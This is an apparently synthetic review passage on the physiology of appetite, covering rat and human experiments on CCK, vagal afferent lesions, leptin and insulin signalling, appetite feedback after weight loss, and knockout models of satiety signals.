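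Experiments on healthy people separate the effect of remembering a meal from the effect of the food itself. *Episodic Memory and Appetite Regulation in Humans* describes a soup bowl that researchers could secretly fill or drain during a meal. People saw either 300 or 500 ml of soup, then ate either 300 or 500 ml. Just after the meal, those who had eaten more reported a larger drop in hunger, and the amount they had seen made little difference. Two and three hours later, the amount eaten no longer predicted hunger, but people who had seen 500 ml were less hungry than those who had seen 300 ml.

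People can misremember a meal as well as forget it, so someone who remembers a small bowl of soup may be hungry later even after eating a large one. The soup results concern hunger ratings, but other experiments measured how much people ate. According to *Cognitive Control of Eating*, people ate fewer snacks in the afternoon after recalling that day's lunch, but recalling the previous day's lunch had no effect. The reminder also worked better a few hours after lunch than one hour after it, as would be expected if people need reminding only once the memory has begun to fade. By contrast, *Interactions between metabolic, reward and cognitive processes in appetite control* reports that people who watched television or played a computer game during a meal ate more snacks afterwards, probably because they remembered less well what they had eaten.

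## Changes in meal frequency that offset changes in meal size, from 1984

The size of a meal also affects how soon the next one begins. Strubbe and Woods (2004), in *The Timing of Meals*, argue that three things normally determine when a rat with unlimited food starts to eat: its internal daily clock, the cycle of light and dark, and the size of its last meal, with larger meals causing longer delays. A treatment that changes meal size should therefore change meal frequency in the opposite direction.

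### Cholecystokinin at every meal

Most of the early CCK experiments measured a single meal, often after a fast. West, Fey and Woods measured intake over whole days in *Cholecystokinin persistently suppresses meal size but not food intake in free-feeding rats* (1984). Each rat had a tube in its abdomen connected to a pump, and a computer recorded its eating and drinking continuously. Whenever the rat began a meal, the pump delivered 0.27 ml of liquid. For four days the liquid was salt solution, which did not change the rats' eating or weight gain. For the next six days the same solution contained 1.1 micrograms of CCK-8.

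Average meal size fell by at least 44 per cent and stayed down for all six days. The rats ate more often, and by the fourth day their total intake had returned to its earlier level. When the infusions stopped, their meals quickly returned to normal.

If meals are 44 per cent smaller, a rat needs 1/0.56 = 1.79 times as many, an increase of 79 per cent, to eat the same amount. The paper's abstract gives the increase in meal number as 162 per cent or more, which is hard to reconcile with this. With 2.62 times as many meals, the rats would have eaten 0.56 × 2.62 = 1.47 times as much as before. Meals would have had to shrink by 62 per cent for the totals to match. Meal number probably rose to at least 162 per cent of its earlier level instead. At 162 per cent, intake would be 0.56 × 1.62 = 0.91 of normal, which would fit the days before it had fully recovered. For example, a rat that used to eat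 ten meals of 2.5 grams would now eat 1.4 grams at a time. Sixteen such meals supply 22.4 grams and eighteen supply 25.2 grams, compared with the original 25.

A follow-up by West, Greenwood and colleagues (1987), *Infusion of cholecystokinin between meals into free-feeding rats*, tested whether more CCK could prevent the extra meals. For six days, seven rats received CCK-8 near the end of every meal. Between meals, the pump kept delivering it in doses that gradually rose from 0.10 to 0.63 micrograms every five minutes. If hunger returns because CCK fades, this should have delayed the next meal.

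Meals shrank by 29.9 per cent, so the rats needed about 43 per cent more meals to maintain their intake. The infusion between meals at first kept the intervals from shortening, which delayed the compensation, but it never made them longer than normal. By the last day the rats were eating often enough to restore their total intake, and they lost weight only temporarily.

### Tolerance to continuous infusion

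A constant supply of CCK had already failed to reduce intake for a different reason, which was tolerance. Crawley and Beinfeld (1983), in *Rapid development of tolerance to the behavioural actions of cholecystokinin*, implanted rats with small pumps that released CCK continuously into the abdomen for two weeks. They detected no change in daily intake or body weight at any point. Within a few hours of implantation, the rats had also stopped responding to test doses of CCK that still produced satiety-related behaviour in rats whose pumps released salt solution.

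Daily intake returned to normal in West's experiments and never changed in Crawley and Beinfeld's, but for different reasons. Crawley and Beinfeld infused CCK continuously, and the CCK channel stopped responding. West gave CCK with each meal, and the channel kept responding, but the rats compensated by eating more often. West's second group also received CCK for much of the day, yet their meals stayed small. The larger dose near the end of each meal may have prevented tolerance because it raised CCK above the background level, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

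Woods (2004) infers in *Gastrointestinal Satiety Signals* that people who took CCK to eat less would probably eat more meals to compensate. He adds that it is too early to judge the treatment, especially with longer-acting versions of the hormone.

### A longer form of the hormone

West's results may partly reflect the form of CCK the pumps delivered. Overduin, Gibbs and colleagues (2014), in *CCK-58 elicits both satiety and satiation in rats*, point out that the rat intestine mainly releases CCK-58, which is 58 amino acids long. The liver removes CCK-8 from the blood but not CCK-58, and in dogs CCK-58 has a half-life of 4.4 minutes, compared with 1.3 for CCK-8.

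Overduin and colleagues gave ten rats condensed milk for four hours a day and injected them with CCK-8, CCK-58 or an inactive liquid just beforehand. Both forms of CCK made the first meal smaller. The second meal came sooner than usual after CCK-8 but not after CCK-58. In further tests, they injected the rats 5 or 30 minutes after the first meal ended. CCK-58 then delayed the second meal relative to the inactive liquid and CCK-8 did not, although the two forms did not differ significantly.

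The natural hormone may therefore contribute to satiety as well as satiation. But four hours after the injections before the first meal, rats had drunk as much milk with either form of CCK as without it. Overduin and colleagues leave open whether CCK-58 at every meal would reduce intake for longer. They cite an experiment by Hsiao and colleagues in which another long form, CCK-33, lengthened the intervals between meals and lowered total intake over two days. That experiment was too short to show whether the reduction would last, because West's rats did not compensate fully until the fourth day.

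### Removing the gut's sensory nerves

Infused CCK falsely signals that the rat has eaten nutrients, whereas destroying the vagal afferents from the gut removes a signal. If CCK leads to smaller and more frequent meals, destroying the afferents should lead to larger and less frequent ones.

Schwartz et al. (1999), in *Gut vagal afferent lesions increase meal size*, surgically cut these fibres in seven rats and compared them with six intact ones. The rats had a liquid diet for 12 hours each night. McDougle, Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Intact vagal gut‐brain signalling prevents hyperphagia and excessive weight gain*, used a more selective method. They injected CCK attached to saporin, a cell-killing toxin, into the clusters of vagal sensory neurons near the base of the skull. Neurons with CCK receptors took up the toxin and died. This method destroys about 80 per cent of the sensory neurons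 that serve the stomach and upper intestine, including many that respond to stretch or to other hormones. It spares the vagal motor neurons, whereas the surgical method removes about half of the motor supply.

| Lesion | Food | Meal size | Number of meals | Total intake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery (Schwartz et al.) | Liquid diet at night | Larger | Fewer | Unchanged, measured in licks |
| Toxin (McDougle and colleagues) | Ordinary chow | Smaller | More | Unchanged |
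| Toxin (McDougle and colleagues) | High in fat and sugar | Larger | More | Higher |

The surgical result matches the prediction, but the chow result is the opposite. McDougle and colleagues infer that in chow-fed rats the nerve mainly maintains satiety between meals, and they note that several earlier studies of rats and mice also found more frequent meals after vagal damage. They think the loss of motor fibres may explain the larger, less frequent meals in some surgical studies. The liquid food may be another reason. Each comparison of meal patterns on chow or the liquid diet involved only 12 or 13 rats.

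Meal size and meal number also affect each other, so either pattern is hard to interpret. A rat that becomes hungry too soon may start its next meal with food still in its gut, and therefore eat less. Weak satiety could then cause small meals, even if the nerve also normally helps to end meals. The two experiments had similar results for total intake. In one group that McDougle and colleagues kept on chow, the lesioned rats ate and weighed the same as the controls for 11 weeks.

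### Where compensation breaks down

This compensation failed when McDougle and colleagues switched rats from chow to a diet high in fat and sugar. Both groups overate at first. After about three weeks, the control rats cut their energy intake back to the level of chow-fed rats, but the lesioned rats kept eating more, and from the third week they had gained significantly more weight than the controls. The same happened in a second group switched 11 weeks after the injections rather than six, so the overeating was not simply a delayed effect of the lesion.

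A stronger attraction to the food probably does not explain this. When rats had to lick a dry spout more and more times to earn a taste of fat or sugar, the lesioned and control rats gave up at about the same point.

A test of nutrient sensing gave a better explanation. McDougle and colleagues put 10 ml of fat, sugar or energy-free methylcellulose into the stomachs of chow-fed rats and measured how much chow they ate. Compared with methylcellulose, fat reduced the control rats' eating for 12 hours, but it did not reduce the lesioned rats' eating in the first two hours. Sugar with about the same energy reduced eating in both groups. The lesion had therefore weakened the response to fat much more than the response to sugar. Glucose may also inhibit eating through the blood, but the sugar solution was so concentrated that it could have reduced appetite by making the rats feel unwell.

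Schwartz et al. also found that glucose and peptone, a partly digested protein, each reduced later intake equally in rats with and without the nerve fibres. Fat did not reduce eating in either group, which may be because they gave at most 10 kcal, about a third of the amount in the later experiment. Their rats had also fasted overnight and then drank glucose rather than eating chow.

The loss also affected how much fatty food rats ate in short tests. In *Chemical lesion of visceral afferents causes transient overconsumption of unfamiliar high-fat diets*, Chavez and colleagues (1997) treated rats with capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot, which in large doses destroys many thin sensory fibres from the internal organs. Five weeks later they began three-hour feeding tests, each after a day without food. Treated and untreated rats ate similar amounts of familiar chow. When first given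 vegetable shortening or a high-fat liquid diet, the treated rats ate at least 50 per cent more than the untreated ones. By the second trial the difference was no longer significant.

Kelly et al. (1999), in *Transient overconsumption of novel foods by deafferentated rats*, repeated the test with other foods. Treated rats again ate 50 per cent more on first exposure to corn oil, but they did not overeat a fat-free cake, so novelty alone was not enough to cause overeating. They also ate more of a mixture of fat and olestra, an indigestible fat substitute, that had the same energy density as chow, mostly because the untreated rats ate unusually little of it. Rats are normally wary of new foods, and capsaicin seems to have reduced that wariness. Some of the overeating that looks like the loss of a satiety signal may therefore be due to reduced caution, though this does not explain the result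 with pure corn oil.

Repeated exposure does not always correct the error. Kelly et al. (2000), in *Capsaicin-treated rats permanently overingest low- but not high-concentration sucrose solutions*, found that treated rats kept drinking too much 10 per cent sucrose. van de Wall, Pomp and colleagues (2005), in *Deafferentation affects short-term but not long-term control of food intake*, gave rats capsaicin soon after birth and later offered them sucrose for an hour at a time. The treated rats persistently drank more than the controls, most of all at 10 per cent, the weakest solution in the experiment. They conclude that the fibres that capsaicin destroys help to control volume. A dilute drink has a lot of volume but little energy, so signals that depend on energy would be slow to replace those fibres.

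Over five days, however, treated rats in the same study did correct their intake of a high-fat milk. At first they drank more milk and ate less chow than the controls, but both amounts then moved to the control level. Their weight gain never differed from that of the controls.

### Fast and slow explanations

The other short-term signals could explain the compensation by themselves. When CCK cuts a meal short, the stomach is less full and fewer nutrients reach the intestine, so inhibition from the stomach and intestine should wear off sooner. If so, the interval before the next meal should shorten, the compensation should be as complete on the first day as on the sixth, and the animal should not have to lose weight first. The compensation should also fail for foods that trigger the remaining signals only weakly.

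A slower signal of energy balance should instead have little effect at first and grow stronger over several days as the energy deficit builds up. It should then push intake above normal until the animal has regained what it lost.

The experiments with condensed milk favour the fast account, because rats ate again sooner after CCK-8 and made up the lost intake within four hours, when fat stores could hardly have changed enough to matter. Other gut hormones are plausible candidates for the signal. Strubbe and Woods report that gastrin-releasing peptide, a hormone that rises during a meal and falls afterwards, delays the next meal when experimenters give it between meals. If a smaller meal releases less of it, the next meal should start earlier.

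West's six-day experiments fit the fast account less well. If a shorter interval after each small meal were enough, intake should have recovered on the first day, but full recovery took until the fourth. In the second experiment, the rats began to eat more often even though they were still receiving increasing doses of CCK between meals. A growing energy deficit would explain both delays. The rats may instead have become tolerant to CCK between meals but remained sensitive to it during meals.

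Body weight provides a further but weak test. The rats in the 1984 experiment lost an average of 12.4 grams on the first day of CCK, then grew at their normal rate and did not catch up until the infusions stopped. A signal that defended body weight should have made them eat more than usual before then. But 12.4 grams of pure fat contains about 110 kcal, more than a laboratory rat usually eats in a day, so much of the loss was probably water and food in the gut. The energy deficit may have been too small to noticeably increase how much they ate.

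The form of the compensation also fits the slow account poorly. Strubbe and Woods propose that adiposity signals such as leptin act mainly by changing the brain's sensitivity to satiety signals. If so, a rat that has lost fat should eat larger meals, whereas West's rats ate small meals more often. But the CCK may have been strong enough to keep meals small, so that only their frequency could change.

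Neither account explains why capsaicin-treated rats overate a fatty food only the first time. The remaining short-term signals were already present at that meal, and the rats went without food for a day before every trial, so they did not come to the second one with a surplus from the first. Chavez and colleagues suggest that redundant controls took over quickly. Learning is one way this could happen. After one meal, a rat may associate the food's taste with its later effects and then use the taste to judge when to stop, though it would still need some intact signal of those effects to learn from.

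The results on the diet high in fat and sugar are the hardest to explain if a slow signal acts alone. The lesioned rats gained extra weight for weeks, which should have put growing pressure on them to eat less, yet they kept overeating. Strubbe and Woods's proposal may explain why. If adiposity signals work by strengthening satiety signals from the gut, they have much less to strengthen once the nerve fibres are gone. The control rats, which still had those fibres, eventually reduced their intake. The lesioned rats' stable weight on chow doesn't contradict this explanation, because their intake never rose on that diet, so a slow signal may have had nothing to correct.

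## Leptin and the slow signals of body fat, from 1994

Fat stores change too slowly to end a meal, but the hormones that track them might still affect meal size. After the discovery of leptin in 1994, researchers tested whether these hormones control how strongly the brain responds to signals from the gut.

### Insulin and leptin

Insulin was an earlier candidate for Kennedy's fat signal. In *Porte and Woods and Insulin as an Adiposity Signal*, Woods (2016) recalls that in the prevailing theories of the 1960s and 1970s, fat mass affected the supply of fuels in the blood, such as glucose and fatty acids. Woods and Porte suspected insulin instead, because its level between meals rises with body fat. In *Chronic intracerebroventricular infusion of insulin reduces food intake and body weight*, Woods, Lotter and colleagues (1979) infused insulin into the fluid-filled spaces of baboons' brains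 over a long period, and the baboons ate less and lost weight. Large doses in the blood instead make animals eat more, because they sharply lower blood glucose.

Fat cells produce leptin, and Clarke and colleagues report that its level in the blood also rises with fat mass. But neither hormone's level depends on fat alone. Insulin rises at meals, and *Neuroendocrine crosstalk between sex and metabolic hormones* reports that leptin falls after a short fast and rises several hours after a meal. If someone fasts for a day and draws 2,000 kcal from a 15 kg fat store, the store shrinks by only about 1.5 per cent, so most of any noticeable drop in leptin would reflect the missed meals rather than the lost fat.

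### Changing the response to CCK

A simple model shows how a slow hormone could change the size of a meal. Suppose each gram of food adds one unit to the satiety signals from the gut, the brain multiplies the total by a sensitivity, and the meal ends when the result reaches a threshold:

meal size = threshold ÷ sensitivity

With a threshold of 500 and a sensitivity of 1, the meal is 500 grams. If weight loss lowers the sensitivity to 0.8, the meal grows to 625 grams, although each gram still produces the same signal in the gut.

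Experiments with CCK support this idea. Barrachina, Martínez and colleagues (1997), in *Synergistic interaction between leptin and cholecystokinin to reduce short-term food intake*, gave low doses of leptin to lean mice that had fasted for 24 hours. Leptin alone did not affect eating for the first three hours, but it reduced eating when the mice also received CCK. Riedy, Chavez and colleagues (1995), in *Central insulin enhances sensitivity to cholecystokinin*, similarly found that insulin infused into rats' brains made CCK more effective.

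The mouse result does not prove that leptin changes the response to CCK, because two doses too weak to work alone can add up to an effective one, as with stretch and CCK earlier. But the two hormones act on many of the same cells. *Leptin and G-protein coupled receptor (GPCR) signaling* reports that most vagal sensory neurons that respond to CCK also respond to leptin, and that most NTS neurons with leptin receptors receive input from CCK-sensitive fibres. CCK in turn increases the amount of leptin in the fluid around the brain and, as May, Liu and colleagues (2016) found in *CCK increases the transport of insulin into the brain*, helps insulin to get there. The slow and fast signals are therefore not independent measurements of the body's energy.

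Hunger weakens the short-term signals, as the model predicts. *The administration of Exendin-4 and CCK affects food intake differentially* cites experiments in which food deprivation made CCK less effective in rats and baboons. GLP-1 also did not reduce eating in fasted rats and mice at doses that worked in fed ones. Falling leptin could explain this, but fasting changes many other things too.

Sensitivity can also fall when leptin is plentiful. *Leptin Resistance in Vagal Afferent Neurons Inhibits Cholecystokinin Signaling and Satiation* describes rats that had become obese on an experimental diet and whose vagal neurons no longer responded normally to leptin. A low dose of CCK reduced eating by 27 per cent in lean rats but had no effect in the obese ones. Ten times that dose reduced eating in both. The loss seems to have developed gradually. When a test made the rats release their own CCK,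 it still reduced eating after four weeks on the diet but not after six. The timing is approximate because each group had only six rats.

### From the forebrain to the hindbrain

Leptin could change the response to CCK by acting on the vagus nerve, the hindbrain (which contains the NTS) or the forebrain. In *Leptin action in the forebrain regulates the hindbrain response to satiety signals*, Morton, Blevins and colleagues (2005) tested the forebrain. They studied Koletsky rats, a strain with a mutation that leaves some animals without leptin receptors. In some of the rats without receptors, they used a virus to add working ones to the arcuate nucleus, the part of the hypothalamus where leptin has its best-known effects on eating. Others received a control virus.

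| Rats | Food eaten in 24 hours | Average meal |
|---|---|---|
| Lean littermates | 21.1 g | 1.48 g |
| No leptin receptors | 32.3 g | 2.59 g |
| No leptin receptors, control virus | 26.1 g | 2.33 g |
| Leptin receptors restored in the arcuate nucleus | 20.4 g | 1.56 g |

The rats without receptors ate meals 75 per cent larger than those of their lean littermates, while the number of meals did not differ significantly. Their total intake was 53 per cent higher, which implies about 13 per cent fewer meals, too small a reduction to offset the larger meals. Rats that received CCK at every meal had restored their intake by eating more often, but the rats without receptors did not make a comparable adjustment. Low sensitivity to satiety signals might explain this, because even a large meal would then suppress hunger for a shorter time than usual.

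Six days after the virus injections, the rats with restored receptors ate 22 per cent less than those given the control virus, entirely because their meals were smaller. The two groups weighed about the same, so weight loss did not cause the difference. This is good evidence that leptin limits meal size through the hypothalamus, though the groups had only five rats each.

The tests with injected CCK were less clear. In untreated rats, 1 microgram reduced a 30-minute meal by 68 per cent in lean animals and 44 per cent in those without leptin receptors. In the virus experiment, the same dose reduced eating by 45 per cent in rats whose receptors the virus had restored, but had no significant effect on rats without receptors. The restored rats responded about as well as the rats without receptors had in the earlier test. The lack of response in the second group without receptors may be partly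 chance, in which case the treatment improved sensitivity to CCK by less than the comparison suggests.

Morton and colleagues found firmer evidence in brain tissue. They counted the NTS neurons in which CCK had switched on c-Fos, a marker of activity, and found an average of 278 per section in lean rats, 180 in rats without leptin receptors and 258 in rats with restored receptors. Changing leptin's action in the forebrain had changed the hindbrain's response to a signal from the gut. But in the rats without receptors, CCK still activated about two thirds of the normal number of neurons and did not significantly reduce eating, so many of these neurons probably have other functions.

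The signal probably travels from the arcuate nucleus to the paraventricular nucleus, another part of the hypothalamus, and from there to the NTS. Some fibres on this route release oxytocin, and a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors weakens leptin's effect on the NTS response to CCK. Leptin also inhibits arcuate neurons that release neuropeptide Y, a transmitter that promotes eating. Infusing neuropeptide Y into the brain enlarges meals and makes hindbrain neurons less sensitive to both CCK and stomach stretch. A shortage of leptin can therefore weaken these two gut channels at once without damaging their sensors.

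Wildman and colleagues had earlier found a normal response to CCK in Koletsky rats, but they used sugar solution rather than chow and a relatively high dose of CCK. Morton and colleagues suggest the dose as one likely reason for the disagreement. Their data support this, because 5 micrograms of CCK reduced eating by about 90 per cent in both lean and obese rats.

Leptin can reduce eating by acting on either the forebrain or the hindbrain. *The Neuroanatomical Axis for Control of Energy Balance* (Grill and Kaplan, 2002) describes experiments in which leptin reduced eating for up to 24 hours after delivery to the fluid-filled space beside the hindbrain. The relation between dose and effect was the same as for delivery to the forebrain. An even smaller dose worked when injected directly into the region that contains the NTS. Having at least two sites of action offers protection if one stops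 working, but not if the hormone is missing.

### Rats whose forebrain is disconnected

Researchers use decerebrate rats, whose brainstem has no connection to the forebrain, to study more closely what the hindbrain can do alone. These rats do not approach food, so they are fed by tube. To measure a meal, researchers drip liquid into the rat's mouth until it stops swallowing.

By this measure, CCK has its normal effect of reducing their meals. Draining sugar solution from the stomach enlarges their meals as much as it does in intact rats, and increasing the solution's concentration changes the effect in the same way in both groups.

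Other experiments tested how decerebrate rats respond to an energy shortage. In one that Grill and Kaplan describe, rats got three meals a day for one week and only the first and third for another. A rat on two meals has to eat 50 per cent more at each to keep its intake constant. Intact rats ate larger meals, but decerebrate rats did not and lost weight throughout the two-meal week.

A further experiment separated the effect of food deprivation from that of an empty stomach. The rats ate under three conditions: with food already in the stomach, with the stomach emptied but no deprivation, and after deprivation. Both intact and decerebrate rats ate more with an empty stomach than with a partly filled one. Intact rats ate twice as much again after deprivation, while decerebrate rats ate no more than they had with an empty stomach. An earlier study had suggested that deprivation increased eating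 in decerebrate rats, but it had compared deprived rats only with rats whose stomachs contained food.

The simplest interpretation is that the forebrain adjusts the hindbrain's response to taste and gut signals according to the body's energy needs. Smith proposed a model of this kind, and Morton's results fit it. However, Grill and Kaplan caution that the surgery may also impair the hindbrain. After the cut, a part of the pons stopped responding to a drug that stimulates eating. Decerebrate rats did eat more when a large dose of insulin sharply lowered their blood glucose, so the hindbrain can increase eating in at least one kind of emergency. The hindbrain's leptin receptors were evidently not enough to make these rats eat more after ordinary food deprivation, but they might contribute in an intact brain.

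### Leptin deficiency

Mice of the ob/ob strain cannot make working leptin, and a few people have mutations with the same effect. Both overeat and become severely obese. Their stomachs still stretch and their intestines still release CCK, but these signals do not make up for the missing hormone. Clarke and colleagues report that leptin treatment reduces food intake in both deficient mice and deficient people, so their brains can still respond to the hormone. Leptin injections do not have this effect in Koletsky rats that lack leptin receptors.

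Leptin deficiency causes more damage than the loss of one gut signal, partly because the brain reacts to leptin's absence. *Integrative Hedonic and Homeostatic Food Intake Regulation by the Central Nervous System* explains that the brain interprets low or absent leptin as a shortage of energy, and responds by increasing appetite and reducing the energy the body uses at rest. A deficient person with large fat stores is therefore as hungry as someone who is starving. The lack of leptin also weakens the signals that might otherwise compensate. In the sensitivity model, sensitivity multiplies every gut signal, so halving it doubles the meal no matter how many signals there are.

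Insulin also rises with body fat, but leptin-deficient mice and people stay obese despite it. Grill and Kaplan report that mice without insulin receptors in the brain also overeat and become obese, so each hormone seems to do something the other cannot fully replace. Animals with mutations lack the signal from birth, so some of their obesity could come from abnormal development. However, when Morton restored the signal in adult rats, their meals shrank within six days, which suggests that much of the effect on eating is reversible.

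### How strongly appetite resists weight loss

Leptin falls when people lose fat, so their appetite should increase. The size of this increase is hard to measure in dieters because they are deliberately trying to eat less. Polidori, Sanghvi and colleagues avoided this problem in *How strongly does appetite counter weight loss* (2016) by using data from a trial of canagliflozin, a diabetes drug that makes the kidneys excrete glucose. People taking it lose energy in their urine without noticing.

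In the 52-week trial, 153 people took the drug and 89 took a placebo, according to NIDDK, the US institute where two of the four researchers worked. The researchers used a mathematical model to calculate how much weight the loss of glucose should have caused. They estimated how much more people were eating from how far their actual weight loss fell short of this. Intake rose by about 100 kcal a day for each kilogram lost, more than three times the corresponding fall in energy expenditure. Weight loss slowed after about six months.

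Suppose someone loses 5 kg and their body uses 30 kcal a day less for each kilogram lost. Their appetite rises to 500 kcal a day above its starting level, while their body needs 150 kcal a day less than before. To stay at the new weight, they have to eat 650 kcal a day less than they would if they followed their appetite.

The same figures show why weight loss slows. If a drug removes 300 kcal a day, weight stops falling when extra eating and lower expenditure together replace that amount:

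weight lost = 300 ÷ (100 + 30) = 2.3 kg

If appetite did not rise, only the fall in expenditure would close the gap, and the person would lose 300 ÷ 30 = 10 kg. In this example, the rise in appetite prevents more than three quarters of that loss.

The researchers calculated what people ate instead of observing it, so the estimate depends on their model. Janssen, which makes the drug, sponsored the trial and employed Polidori. The drug could also have increased appetite directly, but then people would have eaten more from the start of treatment rather than in proportion to the weight they lost. The estimate does not show how much of the effect is due to leptin. *Dietary and Behavioral Strategies for Weight Loss and Weight Loss Maintenance* reports that weight loss also lowers CCK, GLP-1 and PYY. In people who lost about 13 per cent of their weight, ghrelin rose by 23 per cent and was still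 16 per cent above its original level after a year at the lower weight.

A later model separates two ways in which a treatment might work. *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau after Calorie Restriction, GLP-1 Receptor Agonism* uses the equation:

change in intake = −P − k × change in weight

P is the strength of the treatment and k is the strength of the feedback, which is 95 kcal a day per kilogram without treatment. If P is 600, a person at first eats 600 kcal a day less than before. After losing 4 kg, the person eats 600 − 95 × 4 = 220 kcal less. If the treatment also lowers k to 50, the reduction after 4 kg is still 400 kcal, so weight keeps falling for longer. The model fits both numbers to the weight loss that people achieve with diets, drugs or surgery.

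### Whether the body resists weight gain as firmly

Researchers disagree about whether appetite falls after weight gain as much as it rises after weight loss. *Integrative Hedonic and Homeostatic Food Intake Regulation* describes leptin's primary role as increasing hunger when its level drops, which implies that extra leptin matters less. In *The impact of weight loss on the drive to eat*, Guyenet interprets the canagliflozin results as support for a set point that the body defends particularly against weight loss. The trial cannot show that the body defends against loss more than gain, because it had no group that received extra energy without knowing it. Leptin deficiency does not settle the question either, because it shows the effect of having no leptin but not the effect of having more than normal.

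Some evidence suggests that a signal of excess restrains eating. Clarke and colleagues report that leptin treatment reduces food intake in lean mice, though the doses used may raise leptin more than ordinary weight gain would. McDougle and colleagues found that rats with intact vagal nerves at first overate a diet high in fat and sugar but cut back after about three weeks. The experiments on rats with a shared blood supply are weaker evidence about appetite, because the partners of overfed rats ate only slightly less than other rats but had very little fat.

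How much appetite falls with each kilogram gained would strongly affect how much weight people gain when food becomes more attractive. Suppose tastier food increases appetite by 200 kcal a day, and expenditure rises by 30 kcal a day for each kilogram gained. If appetite falls by 100 kcal a day for each kilogram, weight settles after a gain of 200 ÷ (100 + 30) ≈ 1.5 kg. If appetite does not fall, the gain is 200 ÷ 30 ≈ 6.7 kg.

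But a large gain does not prove that resistance is weak. *Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism* represents the system as two lines on a graph. The diet line shows the fat mass that each level of intake produces, and the appetite line shows how much an animal chooses to eat at each level of fat. Fat mass settles where the lines cross. If tastier food moves the whole appetite line upwards, the lines cross at a higher fat mass even when appetite resists gain and loss equally. To distinguish this from weak resistance, researchers would have to measure how intake changes with fat mass while the food stays the same.

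Tissues other than fat may also affect appetite. *Fat-free mass and resting metabolic rate are determinants of energy intake* argues that theories of appetite have focused too much on fat, and links higher energy intake to a larger lean mass and a higher resting metabolic rate. People who gain weight usually gain some lean tissue along with the fat. The added lean tissue could increase their appetite while leptin reduces it, so overall resistance to weight gain could be weak even if the brain responds fully to leptin.

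## Removing satiety receptors, cells and hormones, from 1996

Leptin deficiency shows that losing one hormone can cause severe obesity. In the 1990s researchers began to test whether losing one of the faster signals from the gut would do the same. They used knockout mice, in which they had disabled a chosen gene. A knockout removes a signal completely and for life, whereas a blocking drug removes it for a few hours.

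### Mice without GLP-1 signals

GLP-1 is a gut hormone, but neurons in the brainstem also make it and use it as a transmitter. Scrocchi and colleagues described the first mice without its receptor in *Glucose intolerance but normal satiety in mice with a null mutation* (1996). These mice controlled their blood glucose less well than normal mice. However, the review *Satiation and Stress-Induced Hypophagia* reports that they were lean and ate about as many calories a day as normal mice. According to *The Regulation of Metabolic Homeostasis by Incretins and the Metabolic Hormones*, GLP-1 delivered into the brain reduced eating in normal mice but not in mice without the receptor, so the latter had clearly lost the signal. A later strain from another laboratory, described in *High frequency of germline recombination in Nestin-Cre transgenic mice*, also weighed the same as control mice on a standard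 diet.

The timing of the mice's eating changed, though their daily totals did not show it. *Satiation and Stress-Induced Hypophagia* notes that the knockouts took longer to end their first meal of the night, then made up for the excess by eating less later. West's rats had done the reverse. When they received CCK at every meal, they ate smaller meals more often.

Other researchers removed GLP-1 only from the intestine, by deleting the gene for its precursor in the cells that line the gut. *Reappraising the role of the vagus nerve in GLP‐1‐mediated regulation of eating* reports that this changed neither food intake nor body weight. The researchers did not test meal size. The cells that release GLP-1 also release PYY, so the mice may have kept a second satiety signal. When researchers stimulated these cells in the colon, mice ate less and lost weight, but the effect could have come from either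 hormone.

Deleting the gene for proglucagon, the precursor of GLP-1, throughout the body does not isolate the effect of losing GLP-1, because the same gene also encodes glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose. Takagi, Kinoshita and colleagues found that mice without these peptides resist obesity on a high-fat diet (*Mice Deficient in Proglucagon-Derived Peptides Exhibit Glucose Intolerance on a High-Fat Diet*, 2015), although losing a satiety signal should promote obesity. The loss of glucagon could have outweighed the loss of GLP-1.

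### Mice without CCK or its receptor

Kopin, Mathes and colleagues (1999), in *The cholecystokinin-A receptor mediates inhibition of food intake yet is not essential*, bred mice without the CCK1 receptor. They injected fasted mice with CCK-8 and measured how much liquid food the mice drank in the next 15 minutes. CCK reduced the intake of normal mice by up to 90 per cent but had no effect on the knockouts at any dose. Mice without the other CCK receptor, type B, responded normally. The CCK1 receptor is therefore necessary for injected CCK to reduce eating.

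The CCK-A receptor did not seem necessary for normal weight. Over 19 days of free feeding, the knockouts ate about as much chow as normal mice. Kopin and colleagues also weighed more than 130 animals of each sex and type, at ages up to nearly 300 days, and the growth curves of knockout and normal mice almost coincided. But the knockouts were prone to gallstones. The loss of CCK's action may have been harder to make up for in the gallbladder than in the control of eating.

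Deleting the gene for CCK itself gave a similar result. *Characterization of mice lacking the gene for cholecystokinin* reports normal food intake, fat absorption and weight, although the mice ate more than usual in the light and less in the dark. Mice without the CCK1 receptor kept the normal daily pattern. CCK also acts on the type B receptor, which may explain the difference.

Kopin and colleagues offered two explanations for the knockouts' normal weight. CCK may affect only short-term eating while separate mechanisms control weight, or other satiety signals may have taken over. Both could be true. *The Potential Role of Activating the ATP-Sensitive Potassium Channel*, a review of treatments for overeating, reports that the knockouts eat larger meals but offset them.

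Some deletions have larger effects. Kopin and colleagues point out that mice gain excess weight if they lack the melanocortin-4 receptor, through which POMC neurons promote satiety, or one of the serotonin receptors. One plausible reason is that the melanocortin-4 receptor acts after the brain has combined many signals, so losing it weakens the effects of several at once, whereas CCK is only one of the signals from the gut.

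### Rats with the same loss

The Otsuka Long-Evans Tokushima Fatty (OLETF) rat seemed to contradict the results in mice. This inbred strain lacks the CCK1 receptor because of a spontaneous deletion in the receptor's gene, and *Hyperphagia and obesity in OLETF rats lacking CCK-1 receptors* (2006) describes it as a natural knockout. The rats eat larger meals, do not make up for them by eating less often, and become obese. Many, especially males, also develop diabetes.

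The overeating begins too early to result from obesity or diabetes. *Independent ingestion and microstructure of feeding patterns in infant rats* (2006) reports that OLETF pups already took larger meals and gained more weight two to four days after birth. But the missing receptor is not the only possible cause, because the strain may carry other genetic defects.

*Differential roles for cholecystokinin a receptors in energy balance* compared OLETF rats with knockout mice and suggested that larger meals and higher activity of the neuropeptide Y gene in the dorsomedial hypothalamus might both contribute to the rats' obesity. Neuropeptide Y is a transmitter that promotes eating. Its gene is already more active before the rats become obese, and it stays so when experimenters give them only as much food as normal rats eat, so overeating does not cause the higher activity. Neuropeptide Y also weakens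 the hindbrain's response to gut signals, so OLETF rats might have lost one satiety signal while an overactive hunger signal weakened the remaining ones.

The contrast could reflect a difference between rats and mice. Blevins, Overduin and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Normal feeding and body weight in Fischer 344 rats* by breeding the OLETF version of the receptor gene into the Fischer 344 strain. These rats also lacked the CCK1 receptor, but their weight, daily intake, meal size and meal frequency were normal. They gained no more weight than other Fischer rats during two weeks on a palatable liquid diet.

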